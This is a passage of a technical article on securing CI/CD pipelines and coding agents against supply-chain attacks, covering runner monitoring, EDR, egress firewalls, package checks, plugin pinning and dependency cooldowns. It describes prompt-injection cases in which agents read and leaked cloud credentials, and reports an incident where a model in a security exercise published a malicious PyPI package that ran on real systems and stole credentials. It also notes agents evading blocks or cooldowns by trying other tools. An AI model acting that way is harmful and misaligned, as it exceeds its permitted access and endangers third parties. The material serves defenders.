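StepSecurity says that this download exposed the attack. Sharma (2025) writes in *How StepSecurity Harden Runner Detected Unexpected Microsoft Defender Installation* that Harden-Runner flagged the connection because the host was not in the action's baseline. According to the timeline in Security Affairs' *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files was compromised in supply chain attack*, the company put the start of the incident at around 16:00 UTC on 14 March and was reporting by 23:00 that most versions of the action were compromised. StepSecurity has an interest in this account,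 but it fits the advisory, and an action that lists changed files would not normally need to download a script from a stranger's page.

The detection depended on the attacker's choice to download the Python script. If the malicious commit had contained the script, the job would have contacted no new host, so a baseline of destinations would have raised no alert, and the secrets would still have reached the log. A rule that fires when one process reads another's memory could have caught both versions, and Harden-Runner now has such a rule for the Runner Worker on Linux.

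### Microsoft Defender on GitHub's runners

Four months later, a similar alert had a harmless cause. From 15 July 2025, Harden-Runner recorded `wdavdaemon`, a Microsoft Defender process, connecting to Microsoft's security servers from GitHub's hosted Ubuntu runners. Sharma reports that none of the jobs had these servers in their baselines, so the monitor raised alerts and blocked the connections in jobs set to block mode.

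StepSecurity reported the connections to GitHub, whose support team replied that some machines had received Defender by mistake. The unexpected installations continued until mid-August.

In both cases the monitor correctly detected that a job had contacted a new host, but an analyst could not tell from that alone whether the cause was an attack or a configuration error. Process lineage would have helped, because the tj-actions download came from a process that the changed-files step had started, whereas a system service such as Defender normally starts outside the job's steps. An analyst could also have checked unrelated repositories. If the same process appears in jobs that share no actions or packages, the cause is probably the runner itself.

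Sharma presents the Defender case as a success for Harden-Runner, and it does show that a baseline for each job can detect a change that few customers would otherwise have found. However, Sharma does not report how many other harmless changes set off alerts, so readers cannot judge from this case how much work the monitor creates for a security team.

The mistake also suggests that an EDR sensor can run on a short-lived runner, since Defender for Endpoint is an EDR product and its software was running on GitHub's hosted machines. This doesn't show how well the sensor would detect an attack there.

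### StepSecurity's case against EDR

While Harden-Runner was recording the Defender connections, *When AI Meets CI/CD* (Kurmi, 2025) argued that EDR cannot protect build pipelines that run coding agents. The article recommends Harden-Runner as the remedy. Kurmi writes for StepSecurity, which makes Harden-Runner and benefits if readers accept the argument.

Kurmi's weakest claim is that EDR relies mainly on recognising known bad behaviour. In a table in the article, Kurmi goes further and describes "generic Linux agents" as using "known bad lists only" and being unable to block anything. If the table is meant to cover EDR, both descriptions are wrong. For example, Sophos' behavioural rules blocked Codex's download from python.org, a legitimate site.

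Kurmi cites the tj-actions attack as proof that EDR fails, because the malicious script came from a legitimate host. A rule that checks only the host's reputation would miss such a script. But the script also ran with administrator rights and searched another process's memory for secrets, and behavioural rules can look for both. Kurmi does not report testing an EDR product against the attack, so the example does not show whether one would have caught it.

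The argument that EDR lacks job context is much stronger. An EDR sensor could record `curl`, `python3` and their parent processes without showing that they belonged to a step for listing changed files. It would also have no record of the job's earlier runs, which took place on machines that no longer exist. A download might be routine in one job and alarming in another, and an analyst with only the process records could not easily tell the two apart.

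An organisation can fix part of this itself. GitHub puts the repository, workflow and job names, the commit and the run number in environment variables on the runner. A short script could send these to the EDR service at the start of each job. The organisation would still have to build a baseline for each job, which is a larger task.

Kurmi also objects that EDR records an agent's system calls but not the decisions behind them. The same objection applies to Harden-Runner, because StepSecurity's list of the data it sends includes processes, connections, written files and job details, but no prompts or tool calls. Kurmi raises another problem, which is how to distinguish an agent that installs a needed package from one that installs a malicious package. Job context does not solve this, because if both packages come from the npm registry, both connections match the baseline.

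*Defending Continuous Integration/Continuous Delivery (CI/CD) Environments* (2023), guidance from the US National Security Agency and CISA, recommends EDR for build pipelines as one defence against a compromised library, tool or container image. It also recommends EDR against attackers who change a pipeline's configuration or add a malicious dependency.

The guidance is a weak rebuttal to Kurmi, though. Its only explanation for the recommendation is a sentence about the visibility EDR provides, which does not address machines that exist for only one job. It also advises organisations to block traffic to known malicious addresses, but this would not have stopped a download from GitHub's own host.

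The disagreement is partly about what to call the product. StepSecurity's own summary of the guidance includes the EDR recommendation among those its products help customers follow. A security team can reasonably read the guidance as a reason to put a sensor on every runner, and then ask whether the sensor can attach job details to its records. Ordinary EDR is a sensible start for a self-hosted runner that stays on between jobs, because it is much like any other server. For a hosted runner that lasts ten minutes, a monitor that starts with the job is usually easier to install and produces clearer records.

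### How an agent weakens the baseline

Monitoring against a baseline relies on future runs resembling past ones. Suppose a team adds a coding agent to a workflow and lets developers assign it issues. On Monday the agent fixes a JavaScript test and downloads packages from npm. On Tuesday it updates a Python script and contacts the Python package index. On Wednesday it reads a library's documentation online. All three tasks are legitimate, but Tuesday's and Wednesday's would raise alerts because they contact sites that no earlier run had contacted.

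In block mode, the agent might fail to finish its work, or try another route and trigger more alerts. If the team instead adds each new host to the list, the baseline grows until it permits most of what an attacker would need. More learning does not solve this, because next week's issues may require hosts that no earlier issue needed.

The team can choose a short list of permitted hosts for the agent in advance rather than learning the list from observed traffic. The agent needs to reach its model provider, GitHub and perhaps an internal package registry. If a task requires another site, a person can approve it for that task. This is inconvenient, but each exception then has a reason.

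Keeping the agent out of jobs that do the same thing every time also helps. Each job has its own runner, so the team can run the agent in a job with no release secrets and publish the software from another. The agent proposes a change, a person reviews it, and a fixed script builds and publishes the result. The publishing job can keep a strict baseline because its steps do not vary. If the reviewer misses malicious code in the agent's change, an unexpected connection from the publishing job may still expose it.

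Separate jobs can affect one another. Kurmi notes that an attacker could trick an agent into writing a comment or creating a pull request that starts another workflow. The harmful command would then run in a job with no agent. A monitor needs to record the comment or pull request that triggered the job, and the account that created it, so an analyst can connect the two runs.

Some rules work without a baseline. A job that sorts new issues does not need to read another process's memory or change the release workflow, whatever the issues contain. Rules that prohibit such actions remain useful when the agent's ordinary behaviour is hard to predict.

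### Agents that outsiders can start

Anyone with a GitHub account can usually open an issue on a public repository. If a new issue starts a coding agent, the person who opened it can write part of the agent's input, which makes prompt injection possible. *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, published by Wiz, a cloud security company that sells pipeline security products, examines this risk in four popular actions. Wiz found one of them, Anthropic's Claude Code Action, in more than 12,000 public workflows.

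The type of event that triggers a workflow affects which credentials are on the runner. A pull request from a fork (an outsider's copy of the repository) normally starts a workflow without access to the project's secrets, but workflows triggered by issues and comments can have access to them. A monitor that recorded only "an agent ran a command" would miss this difference.

All the actions Wiz reviewed insert text from issues or pull requests into the model's prompt. Some remove part of what an attacker could hide there. Claude Code Action, for example, strips invisible characters and comments that GitHub does not display. This does not help when the malicious request is visible and looks like a normal task, and Wiz concludes that no complete defence exists.

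Claude Code Action and OpenAI's Codex action check who started a run. By default, they accept only people and programs with permission to change the repository. Both let a project relax this rule for automated accounts, and Wiz found that outsiders could exploit the exceptions. The actions did not properly distinguish an app that the project had installed from one that an outsider controlled. In another case, an outsider could make Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies, appear to be the account that started a run.

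These bypasses worked only if a project had relaxed the default settings, but Wiz found several popular projects that had made an exception for Dependabot. After Wiz reported the problems, OpenAI introduced a more precise setting and stopped trusting Dependabot automatically. Anthropic clarified in its documentation that a permitted bot does not need write access. Updating Claude Code Action may not remove a risky exception, so projects that use it should review their own lists of permitted bots.

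Wiz's researchers also tested what an injected request could obtain. A workflow often signs in to a cloud service before the agent starts, and this step may leave a credentials file on the runner. The researchers found that models protected GitHub's own secrets carefully but did not always treat these files as sensitive. In one test, Google's Gemini read a credentials file in response to an issue that looked like a request for routine project information. It refused to put the contents in a new issue but printed them in the workflow log.

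Claude Code Action exposed credentials in a similar way when the project had switched on full output. The model recognised the secret only after reading the file, and by then the action had copied the result into the log.

A monitor could detect the read if it records access to credential files. Harden-Runner's documentation describes file events only for files that a process writes, so the tool might miss a read unless the file's name appeared in a command. A more useful record would also include the trigger, showing that an outsider opened an issue, the issue started an agent, and the agent opened a cloud credential that the task did not require. A team could reasonably block that sequence, even though the same read might be routine in a deployment job.

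Projects can also limit who starts the agent. GitHub (2026) planned rules that restrict which people, apps and events may start a workflow, and has since released them in public preview. Even with these rules, a trusted developer may still ask the agent to read an issue that a stranger wrote.

### Secrets that leave through GitHub

Egress rules are designed to stop attacks that send data out of the pipeline. When StepSecurity extended Harden-Runner's block mode to macOS and Windows hosted runners in July 2026, it argued that the worst recent attacks on GitHub Actions all relied on connecting to an outside server. Its examples were Megalodon, which took secrets across 5,500 public repositories, and GhostAction, which stole more than 3,000 secrets. A strict list of permitted hosts is a good defence against such attacks.

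A monitor that flags new network destinations does not help if the attacker can collect the secrets from GitHub. Suppose an issue contains an injected instruction to include a cloud key in the reply. The agent reads the key and posts it in a comment, which is how it normally answers issues. The connection goes to the same GitHub server that every earlier run contacted, so the monitor flags nothing. The attacker can then read the comment in a browser.

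Recording the full web address would add little, because a comment containing a key goes to the same address as one without. It would help if the agent wrote to a different repository from the one it was working on. The workflow log is even harder to control with egress rules, because the runner has to send its log to GitHub for the service to work.

The best protection is to keep valuable credentials off the agent's runner. A project can also give the agent a token that cannot post comments. A separate job without an agent can then check the proposed reply for secrets before posting it. This check examines the text that could leak a secret, though it may miss an encoded key.

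Harden-Runner can also search build logs for secrets and report where they appear, with most of each value masked. In a public repository, someone may copy a secret even if the team deletes the log quickly, so the team should also replace the secret.

### GitHub's firewalls

GitHub's coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, runs on a GitHub Actions machine. By default, a firewall limits the agent's internet access. If the agent tries to contact a blocked host, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request, so reviewers can see the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it alongside the agent's code.

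The firewall's default list of permitted hosts includes package registries for many programming languages, container registries and Linux package servers, so that the agent can install what it needs. GitHub also always permits the hosts Copilot uses to work with GitHub. The firewall could therefore stop a malicious package from sending a key to an unknown server, but it would not normally stop the agent from downloading the package.

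According to the documentation, the firewall also covers only processes that the agent starts through its Bash tool. It does not cover MCP servers or the setup steps that a project runs before the agent begins, including any malicious package installed during setup. GitHub also warns that a sophisticated attack may bypass the firewall. The firewall applies to Copilot's cloud agent and code review, so a team that runs Claude Code in an ordinary workflow needs another way to control the agent's traffic.

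Organisations have been able to manage the firewall centrally since April 2026. An administrator can turn it on for every repository and prevent individual repositories from adding hosts, according to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026). By default, each repository has its own settings. These are worth checking in an existing installation, because someone on a project may have switched the firewall off or permitted a host for a task that ended long ago.

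GitHub Actions has had no equally simple control for ordinary jobs. In its March security roadmap, GitHub (2026) acknowledged that hosted runners allow unrestricted outbound access. Since 2024, some customers have been able to restrict this access by placing hosted runners inside their own private network on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where their existing firewall rules apply (GitHub, 2024). This requires an Azure network and someone to maintain it.

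GitHub's roadmap includes an egress firewall for all kinds of jobs on hosted runners. GitHub set a target of six to nine months for a public preview, which would fall between late September and late December 2026. An organisation would first use the firewall to record traffic and then decide what to block. GitHub says the firewall will link each request to the workflow run, job, step and command that made it.

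The planned firewall would run outside the runner's virtual machine, so an attacker with administrator rights on the runner could not switch it off. The tj-actions script ran with administrator rights, and a similar script could try to disable a monitor inside the machine before stealing anything. However, a firewall outside the machine cannot observe processes directly. To identify the command behind a request, it would presumably need information from inside the runner, which an attacker might be able to falsify even if the firewall still blocked the request.

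GitHub also plans to add process and file monitoring to its runners, which it describes as treating them as "protected endpoints". This would provide much of what EDR does, with job details already attached. The firewall alone would still allow connections to GitHub and approved package registries.

In October, GitHub (2026) released a separate package firewall in public preview. It sits between package registries and the runners or coding agents that use them, and checks each package request for signs of malicious activity, even if an egress rule would allow the request.

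## Checking a dependency before it is installed

A package firewall has to decide whether to allow a package before any of its code has run, and the network connection provides no useful evidence for that decision. On 31 March 2026, an attacker used a compromised npm account to publish malicious versions of axios, a JavaScript library for making web requests. These versions added a dependency that installed a remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control the machine (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, 2026). Axios has more than 100 million downloads a week, according to Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026).

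Anyone who installed one of these versions ran an ordinary `npm install` command, which contacted the usual registry. Checking the host's reputation therefore could not reveal the attack. Checking the hash could not reveal it either, because a hash only identifies the file the attacker uploaded.

The useful differences between an attack and an ordinary install are in the release's history and the agent's reason for installing it. A monitor can check both before installation, but every check misses some attacks.

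### Evidence about a release

If the exact version is already in the lockfile and its hash matches, the install adds nothing new to the project. The match is good evidence for allowing the install when a person reviewed the change that added the entry. If the agent added it an hour ago, the lockfile only records the agent's own choice. `npm ci` installs what the lockfile lists and stops if the lockfile disagrees with the project's declared dependencies, whereas `npm install` may update the lockfile. Without a lockfile, a version range such as `^1.0.0` accepts any later 1.x release, including one an attacker has just published.

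A version's age shows how long other people have had to examine it, but not whether anyone did. Attackers can also be patient. The attacker who planted a backdoor in the compression tool XZ Utils in 2024 had first spent a long time winning the maintainer's trust.

A change of maintainer can be a sign that someone has taken over an abandoned package. The AUR, a collection of community packages for Arch Linux, stopped letting users adopt orphaned packages after two takeovers, according to *Package manager trends* (2026). An expired domain in a maintainer's email address is another warning sign, because whoever buys the domain may be able to reset the maintainer's password. But most new maintainers are harmless, and an attacker who uses the existing maintainer's account, as in the axios attack, may leave the list of maintainers unchanged.

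A build attestation is a signed statement that names the build service and the source code behind a package. A valid one shows that the archive came from the project's release workflow, not from an attacker's computer. It does not show that the source is safe, because an attacker who gets a malicious commit into the repository or takes control of the release workflow can obtain a genuine attestation. Many harmless packages have no attestation, so a missing one is weak evidence of a problem unless the project's earlier releases had them.

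A new install script deserves attention, especially in a release that is supposed to fix a small bug. *Package manager trends* reports that npm 12 blocks install scripts by default and lets a project list the packages that may run them. In the axios attack, the trojan came through an added dependency, so a check of axios's own scripts could have missed it. A monitor should therefore compare the whole list of packages before and after an update.

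Some attackers give a malicious package a name that resembles a popular one. A simple detector counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one name into the other. It would flag `reqests`, which is one edit away from the Python library `requests`. But it would also flag `preact`, a legitimate library one edit away from `react`, and it would probably miss a made-up name such as `lodash-helpers`, which is eight edits from `lodash` although a developer might easily assume that the same people wrote it. A similar name justifies a closer look at a package but is a poor reason to refuse it.

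The last check compares the package with the agent's task. If a developer asks an agent to add axios, installing axios fits the request, though that doesn't show the version is safe. If the developer asked only to fix a spelling mistake in a README, a new networking library needs an explanation. The monitor should record where the package name first appeared, which could be the developer's prompt, a project file, a web page or the model's reply. A name from a web page may be the result of prompt injection. Few packages will match the request by name, however, because most are installed as dependencies of other packages.

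### Packages that nobody chose

Developers who add a library by hand have at least chosen it by name, but a coding agent may add one during a larger task, and the developer may not notice until reviewing the finished change, if at all. Datadog notes that it is hard to track which library versions a coding agent uses.

An agent's choice of dependencies may also be predictable. Tencent (2026) warns that attackers can study which dependencies a particular model tends to install, then exploit known flaws in them or plant malicious code. Tencent has an interest in the warning because it built a plugin that checks an agent's decisions through hooks. Still, the attack would need no access to the victim's machine, since an attacker could give the same model similar tasks and record what it installs.

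Models sometimes request packages that do not exist. The install then fails harmlessly, unless an attacker has predicted the name and registered it, in which case the command installs the attacker's code. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2024) found that at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open models did not exist. These percentages should not be used as estimates for a current agent, because newer models have replaced the ones tested and a coding agent can search the registry or read an error message before it settles on a name.

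A team can use its own records to measure what share of the agent's requests for packages new to the project were for packages missing from the registry. This figure leaves out invented names that somebody has already registered, which are the dangerous ones. The list of missing names is also useful, because an agent may invent the same name again. If one of those names later appears on the registry, the team should treat the new package with suspicion.

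Searching the registry protects the agent only while the package name is unregistered. Once an attacker registers it, the search returns a real package, perhaps with a convincing description. The package's age and its publisher's history are then better evidence of its safety than its existence is.

### The package that Claude Mythos 5 published

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had exploited an unregistered name. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. According to the prompt, the model, Claude Mythos 5, was in a simulation without internet access, but it had real access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner.

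The model found a fictional company's setup instructions for new developers, which told them to install a Python package from PyPI, the public Python registry. No package of that name existed. The model reasoned that if it published one, the company's systems would install it. It found a free email provider, opened a PyPI account and uploaded a malicious package under that name.

The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's security systems removed it. One of the 15 was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The package stole credentials from the scanner, and the model used them to get further into the company's infrastructure.

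Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that it was not on the real internet, partly because it did not recognise the certificate authorities behind its encrypted connections and partly because the year on the machines was 2026. Anthropic, assessing its own model, considers the incident closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but says the lengths the model went to "fall short of ideal behavior". The company had asked METR, an independent evaluation organisation, for a review.

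The incident confirms that an unregistered package name in someone's instructions is an opening for attackers, and that a model can find and use it without help. It does not measure the problem of invented package names, because the model was the attacker and not a careless installer. Organisations can partly close the opening by searching their documentation for unregistered package names and by allowing internal packages to come only from the internal registry.

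Most of the checks above would have had little to compare, because the package had no earlier versions and therefore no previous maintainer or install script. But any system that refused packages less than a day old would have been safe. The scanner could not have followed that rule, since its job was to install new packages. It needed to run them on a machine without credentials worth stealing.

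### Plugins and skills

Coding agents also install software made for agents. A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. A plugin can combine skills with hooks and connections to MCP servers. Developers get both from marketplaces that are much younger than npm or PyPI.

SentinelOne's *When Your AI Coding Plugin Starts Picking Your Dependencies* points out that marketplace skills can teach an agent how to manage dependencies, which can influence the packages it installs later. An attacker may only need to include an instruction to prefer a certain package, rather than hide malicious code in the skill. The monitor would then record the agent installing that package from the usual registry as part of the task.

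A skill can start installing malicious code after it passes marketplace review. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a January 2026 demonstration by SafeDep researchers. A Python script can list its dependencies in a comment at the top, and `uv run` installs them before running the script. In the demonstration, the script names a package without fixing its version. During the review, the package is harmless or does not exist yet. The attacker later publishes a malicious version, and the next `uv run` installs it, although no file in the skill has changed. A reviewer could not have found the unpublished malicious code, but could have rejected the script for not fixing the version.

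Remote tools have the same gap. Red Hat's *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* (2026) notes that the operator of an MCP server can change what it returns without a commit, a review or a run of the build pipeline. Pinning the server's address in the plugin does not prevent this.

AIR, a company that sells a vetted marketplace for agent add-ons, tested how far a malicious skill could spread. It published one on a popular marketplace and promoted it with an Instagram advertisement, and the skill reached about 26,000 agents. According to Aviatrix, every security scanner AIR tried had marked the skill as safe. AIR's code only collected email addresses, so the scanners had less to detect than they would in a real attack.

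### Plugin4Shell

Marketplaces try to prevent such changes by pinning, which means that they review a plugin at one commit and record the commit's hash. In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* disclosed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI asked for the pinned commit but never checked that they had received it. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, explains how this worked in the first three:

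1. A marketplace reviews a plugin and records the hash, a string of 40 characters.
2. An attacker who controls the plugin's repository creates a branch with those 40 characters as its name, points it at different code and makes it the default branch.
3. The agent asks git, the version-control program, for the hash. When a branch and a commit both fit the name, git chooses the branch.
4. The agent installs the attacker's code and reports a successful install at the pinned commit.

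Gemini CLI made a different mistake with the same result. It downloaded the right commit, but a default branch named `FETCH_HEAD` could redirect the git command it ran next.

The attack can also reach plugins that are already installed. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, and they repeat the faulty step when the marketplace pins a newer commit. Developers would not have to click anything, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026). But the attacker must control the plugin's repository, either as its original author or by taking it over. AIR says it had earlier found 925 skills in use with hijacked repositories.

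GitHub rejects branch names made of 40 hexadecimal characters, but Bitbucket and self-hosted git servers allow them. A marketplace that accepted only plugins hosted on GitHub would therefore have blocked the attack on three of the agents, but not the one on Gemini CLI.

The remedy is for the agent to check which commit the files belong to after git has placed them on disk, and to stop if it is not the pinned one. Anthropic added this check in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot by 21 September, and Google decided to retire Gemini CLI without one, so a team should look for old installations of both.

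AIR overstates its discovery by calling the flaw the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, since SafeDep had demonstrated its own attack eight months earlier. AIR's technical account is convincing, though, and two of the vendors changed their products because of it.

The false record is the worst part for a monitor, because an agent's log would have shown the reviewed commit while different code was on the disk. A package manager that follows a lockfile avoids this mistake because it computes the hash of the file it receives. A team can do something similar for plugins by comparing the installed files with the copy it reviewed.

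### Cooldowns and where they work

A cooldown is a rule that blocks package versions published less than a set time ago. It does not examine the package, so it relies on somebody else finding and removing a malicious release before the waiting period ends.

Many organisations have been installing releases much faster than that. Datadog, which sells tools for finding compromised packages, reported in February 2026 that half of organisations it studied used at least one dependency within a day of its release. Automated updates contribute to this. Tanaka and colleagues cite earlier research in which 56.2% of update schedules in Dependabot configurations were daily and outside automation merged about 8% of Dependabot's pull requests.

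Support for cooldowns has spread quickly since September 2025. The table draws mainly on *Package managers need to cool down* (2026).

| Tool | Setting | Available since | Detail to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm | `min-release-age` | 11.10.0, February 2026 | A number means days |
| pnpm | `minimumReleaseAge` | 10.16, September 2025 | A number means minutes |
| Yarn | `npmMinimalAgeGate` | 4.10.0, September 2025 | A plain number means minutes |
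| Bun | `minimumReleaseAge` | 1.3, October 2025 | Set in `bunfig.toml` |
| pip | `--uploaded-prior-to` | 26.0, January 2026 | Relative periods such as seven days need 26.1 |
| uv | `--exclude-newer` | Relative periods since 0.9.17, December 2025 | A fixed date does not move forward with time |
| Poetry | `solver.min-release-age` | 2.4.0 | Older versions lack the setting |
| Bundler (Ruby) | `cooldown` | 4.0.13, June 2026 | Versions in the lockfile are exempt |
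| Cargo (Rust) | `-Zmin-publish-age` | August 2026 | Only in the experimental "nightly" version |

A built-in delay on installing new releases was still under discussion for Go and Composer, the PHP package manager, and *Package managers need to cool down* found no discussion of one for Maven, Gradle or Swift. Teams that use these tools can still delay automatic updates with Dependabot or Renovate, but neither stops a developer or an agent from installing a new release directly.

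npm counts the cooldown in days and pnpm counts it in minutes, so seven days is `7` in npm and `10080` in pnpm. A developer who copies the `7` from npm to pnpm gets a cooldown of seven minutes. According to mcollina's *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn*, pnpm has waited one day by default since version 11, so the copied number would make the project less safe than no setting at all.

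A misspelled setting may also do nothing. Tanaka and colleagues found a repository whose Dependabot file contained `default: 4` instead of `default-days: 4`, so Dependabot delayed no updates. In the compromise of Nx, a JavaScript build tool, an old version of pnpm ignored its cooldown setting. npm 12 and pnpm 12 report an error for settings they do not recognise. With older versions, the only sure test is to request a package published that day and confirm that the install fails.

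Dependabot measures the age of a GitHub action from the date of the commit behind its tag, so an action released yesterday from a 100-day-old commit would pass a seven-day minimum age. An attacker could also backdate a commit, because the person who makes a commit can set its date.

A coding agent can bypass a cooldown set in a project's configuration. The cooldown covers only installs in that project, and the agent may run `pip install` in a temporary directory or switch to another package manager. It may also read the error message and retry with an option that turns the cooldown off, just as Codex tried other download tools when Sophos's rules blocked it. The cooldown is harder to avoid when an internal registry enforces it and every install has to go through that registry. Where that isn't possible, a hook should at least record any command that sets the waiting period to zero or exempts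 a package from it.

### How many attacks a delay would have stopped

According to Willison in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, William Woodruff's November 2025 article gave dependency cooldowns their name. Woodruff examined ten supply-chain attacks and found that in eight of them, the attacker had less than a week before the malicious release was discovered or removed, so a seven-day cooldown would have protected most users. Ten hand-picked attacks are too few for a reliable percentage, and the sample cannot include backdoors that nobody has found yet.

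Several recent cases had much shorter windows. The table compares three possible waiting periods, including the 48 hours that some teams use.

| Malicious release | Time before discovery or removal | 2-hour wait | 12-hour wait | 48-hour wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI package from Claude Mythos 5 | About 1 hour | Enough | Enough | Enough |
| axios | About 3 hours | Too short | Enough | Enough |
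| s1ngularity attack on npm packages | About 4 hours | Too short | Enough | Enough |
| Claude Code extension for Cursor | About 11 hours | Too short | Barely enough | Enough |

The backdoored versions of the Claude Code extension were available for about 11 hours, so a 48-hour rule would have protected users, but only if it covered editor extensions. Cooldowns in npm and pip do not. VS Code, the editor on which Cursor is based, delays automatic extension updates by two hours by default, which would have been too short. That delay also does not apply to first-time installs, manual updates, or extensions from trusted publishers, including Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI.

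Exempting trusted publishers from the delay is convenient, but it removes the protection if an attacker takes over a trusted account. An organisation that uses Claude Code and therefore exempts Anthropic would have no delay before installing a malicious release published under Anthropic's name.

A twelve-hour delay covers every case in the table, though only barely for the extension. A longer delay allows more time to discover a problem, and to act on it if the release comes out on a Friday evening. Of the Dependabot configurations with a general delay that Tanaka and colleagues studied, 64.3% used seven days. This may partly reflect the tools that check such files. Warnings from these tools prompted 43 of the 75 adoptions made purely for security reasons, and one of the tools, zizmor, warns by default about any delay shorter than seven days.

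By the end of April 2026, only 135 of the 1,462 popular repositories that study followed had adopted a cooldown. Dependabot has since made a three-day cooldown its default, so many more projects now have one, including some that never chose it.

### The cost of waiting for a fix

The newest version of a package sometimes fixes a dangerous flaw. A seven-day cooldown helps protect a project against malicious new releases, but it can also leave the project exposed to attacks on that flaw for a week after the fix is released, when details of the flaw are often public.

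Several tools try to avoid this by treating security updates separately. Dependabot ignores the cooldown for them and also turns off the project's own waiting period in pnpm and recent versions of Yarn, which could otherwise still block the fix. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the delay when a security advisory covers the version a project already uses. Cargo's design has no list of exceptions. Instead, the developer requests the exact new version, and the lockfile records that choice.

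These exemptions work only if someone has published an advisory. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and the fixed version is then delayed like any other release. An exemption also lets in newly released code when developers are in a hurry, which would help an attacker who had stolen the maintainer's account. A person should confirm that the advisory lists the version the agent is trying to install, and check the other evidence about the release before approving it.

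### Someone has to install first

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that a cooldown, which delays the installation of new releases, protects its users by leaving the risk to people who have not configured one. Those people install the new version, some are attacked, and the registry removes the package before the cautious users install it. If everyone waited a week, someone would still have to discover the malicious release.

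A rough calculation shows how this could weaken cooldowns as they spread. Suppose that discovery requires a certain number of victims and takes R hours when everyone installs immediately. If a share q of users waits, new victims appear more slowly, and discovery takes:

R / (1 − q)

For axios, R was about 3 hours. If 90% of users had been waiting, discovery would have taken about 30 hours, so a 24-hour cooldown would have expired too early, but a 48-hour one would still have worked. If 99% had been waiting, discovery would have taken about 300 hours, or more than twelve days, and even a seven-day cooldown would have failed.

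Scanning can also uncover malware, without relying on victims to report it. Security companies scan new releases, and the npm registry now checks packages for malware at publication. PyPI's security systems removed the package from Claude Mythos 5 within about an hour. Scanners work at the same speed however many users wait, so the calculation is too pessimistic for malware they find. It is more realistic for malicious code that stays inactive on a scanner's machine and runs only in a real project. Datadog expects patient attackers to delay their code in this way as cooldowns become common.

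The free-rider essay proposes that the registry should hold each new version in a queue before anyone can install it. Scanners and volunteers could examine it there, and maintainers would get a notice that might alert them to a release they had not made. This would protect everyone equally, including a developer or agent that runs a single `pip install` outside any configured project. The Debian operating system has long held packages for two to ten days before they enter its "testing" version. gem.coop, a community server for Ruby packages, offers an address where new releases appear only after 48 hours.

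A queue is the better design for the ecosystem, but a single organisation cannot impose one on npm or PyPI. It can use a cooldown today. The objection to cooldowns is a reason for the organisation to also help find malicious releases, for instance by running new versions on an isolated machine with no real credentials.

Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* makes a different objection, which is that waiting allows time for problems to be found but does not establish that a package is trustworthy. Sonatype sells a repository firewall that quarantines suspicious releases, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. The objection is still right, because a package with a long-planned backdoor would also pass an eight-day waiting period.

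### Allow, hold or refuse

An agent needs a clear answer to each package request. "Allow" lets the install proceed but blocks install scripts unless the team has approved them. "Hold" stops the install until a person decides or the waiting period ends. In an unattended build pipeline, a hold should fail the job. "Refuse" is for cases with no adequate ordinary explanation.

If several rows of the table apply, "refuse" overrides "hold", and "hold" overrides "allow". The agent should receive the reason for the decision and an instruction not to look for another source. Seven days is a reasonable starting cooldown, and a team can shorten it where late updates cause real trouble.

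| What the check finds | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The version is in a lockfile that a person reviewed, and the hash matches | Allow | The install brings in nothing new |
| A new version of an existing dependency is past the cooldown, with the same publisher and no new scripts or dependencies | Allow | Others have had time to examine it, and its history is consistent |
| The developer named the package, and it is past the cooldown with an established history | Allow | The install fits the request |
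| The version is younger than the cooldown | Hold | Most known attacks came to light within days |
| The version is younger than the cooldown but fixes a published flaw in the project | Hold for a quick review | Waiting has its own risk, so a person should confirm the advisory and the version |
| The agent chose a package that no person requested | Hold | The name may come from an injected instruction or from the model's imagination |
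| The publisher is new, a usual attestation is missing, or a small update adds a script or dependency | Hold | Each has harmless causes but also fits a takeover |
| The name closely resembles that of a popular package | Hold | The agent or developer may have meant the other one |
| A plugin or skill uses a dependency without a fixed version, or a remote tool server | Hold | Its behaviour can change after the review |
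| The registry has no package of that name | Refuse, and record the name | An attacker may register it later |
| An internal package name resolves to a public registry | Refuse | A stranger may have registered the name |
| The hash differs from the lockfile, or a plugin's files differ from the pinned commit | Refuse | The code is not what the team reviewed |
| The registry or a trusted malware list reports the version as malicious | Refuse | Someone has already found the attack |

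## Judging a package by what it does when it runs

A package that passes every check before installation may still be malicious, so a monitor also needs to check what it does when it runs. The table compares two invented packages, each with an install script that downloads a program from GitHub. The harmless package does this because it needs a compiled program that differs between operating systems, while the malicious one downloads a program that steals credentials.

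| Step | Type of event | Harmless package | Malicious package |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Process | npm starts a shell, which runs `node install.js` | Same |
| 2 | Network | `node` connects to GitHub's download server | Same |
| 3 | File | `node` saves a program in the package's own directory | Same |
| 4 | Process | `node` starts the program | Same |
| 5 | File | The program opens the system libraries it needs | Same |
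| 6 | File | The program prints its version number and exits | **First difference:** the program reads `~/.npmrc` and `~/.aws/credentials` |
| 7 | Network | None | The program sends the contents to GitHub |
| 8 | File | None | The program adds a start-up command to a coding agent's settings |

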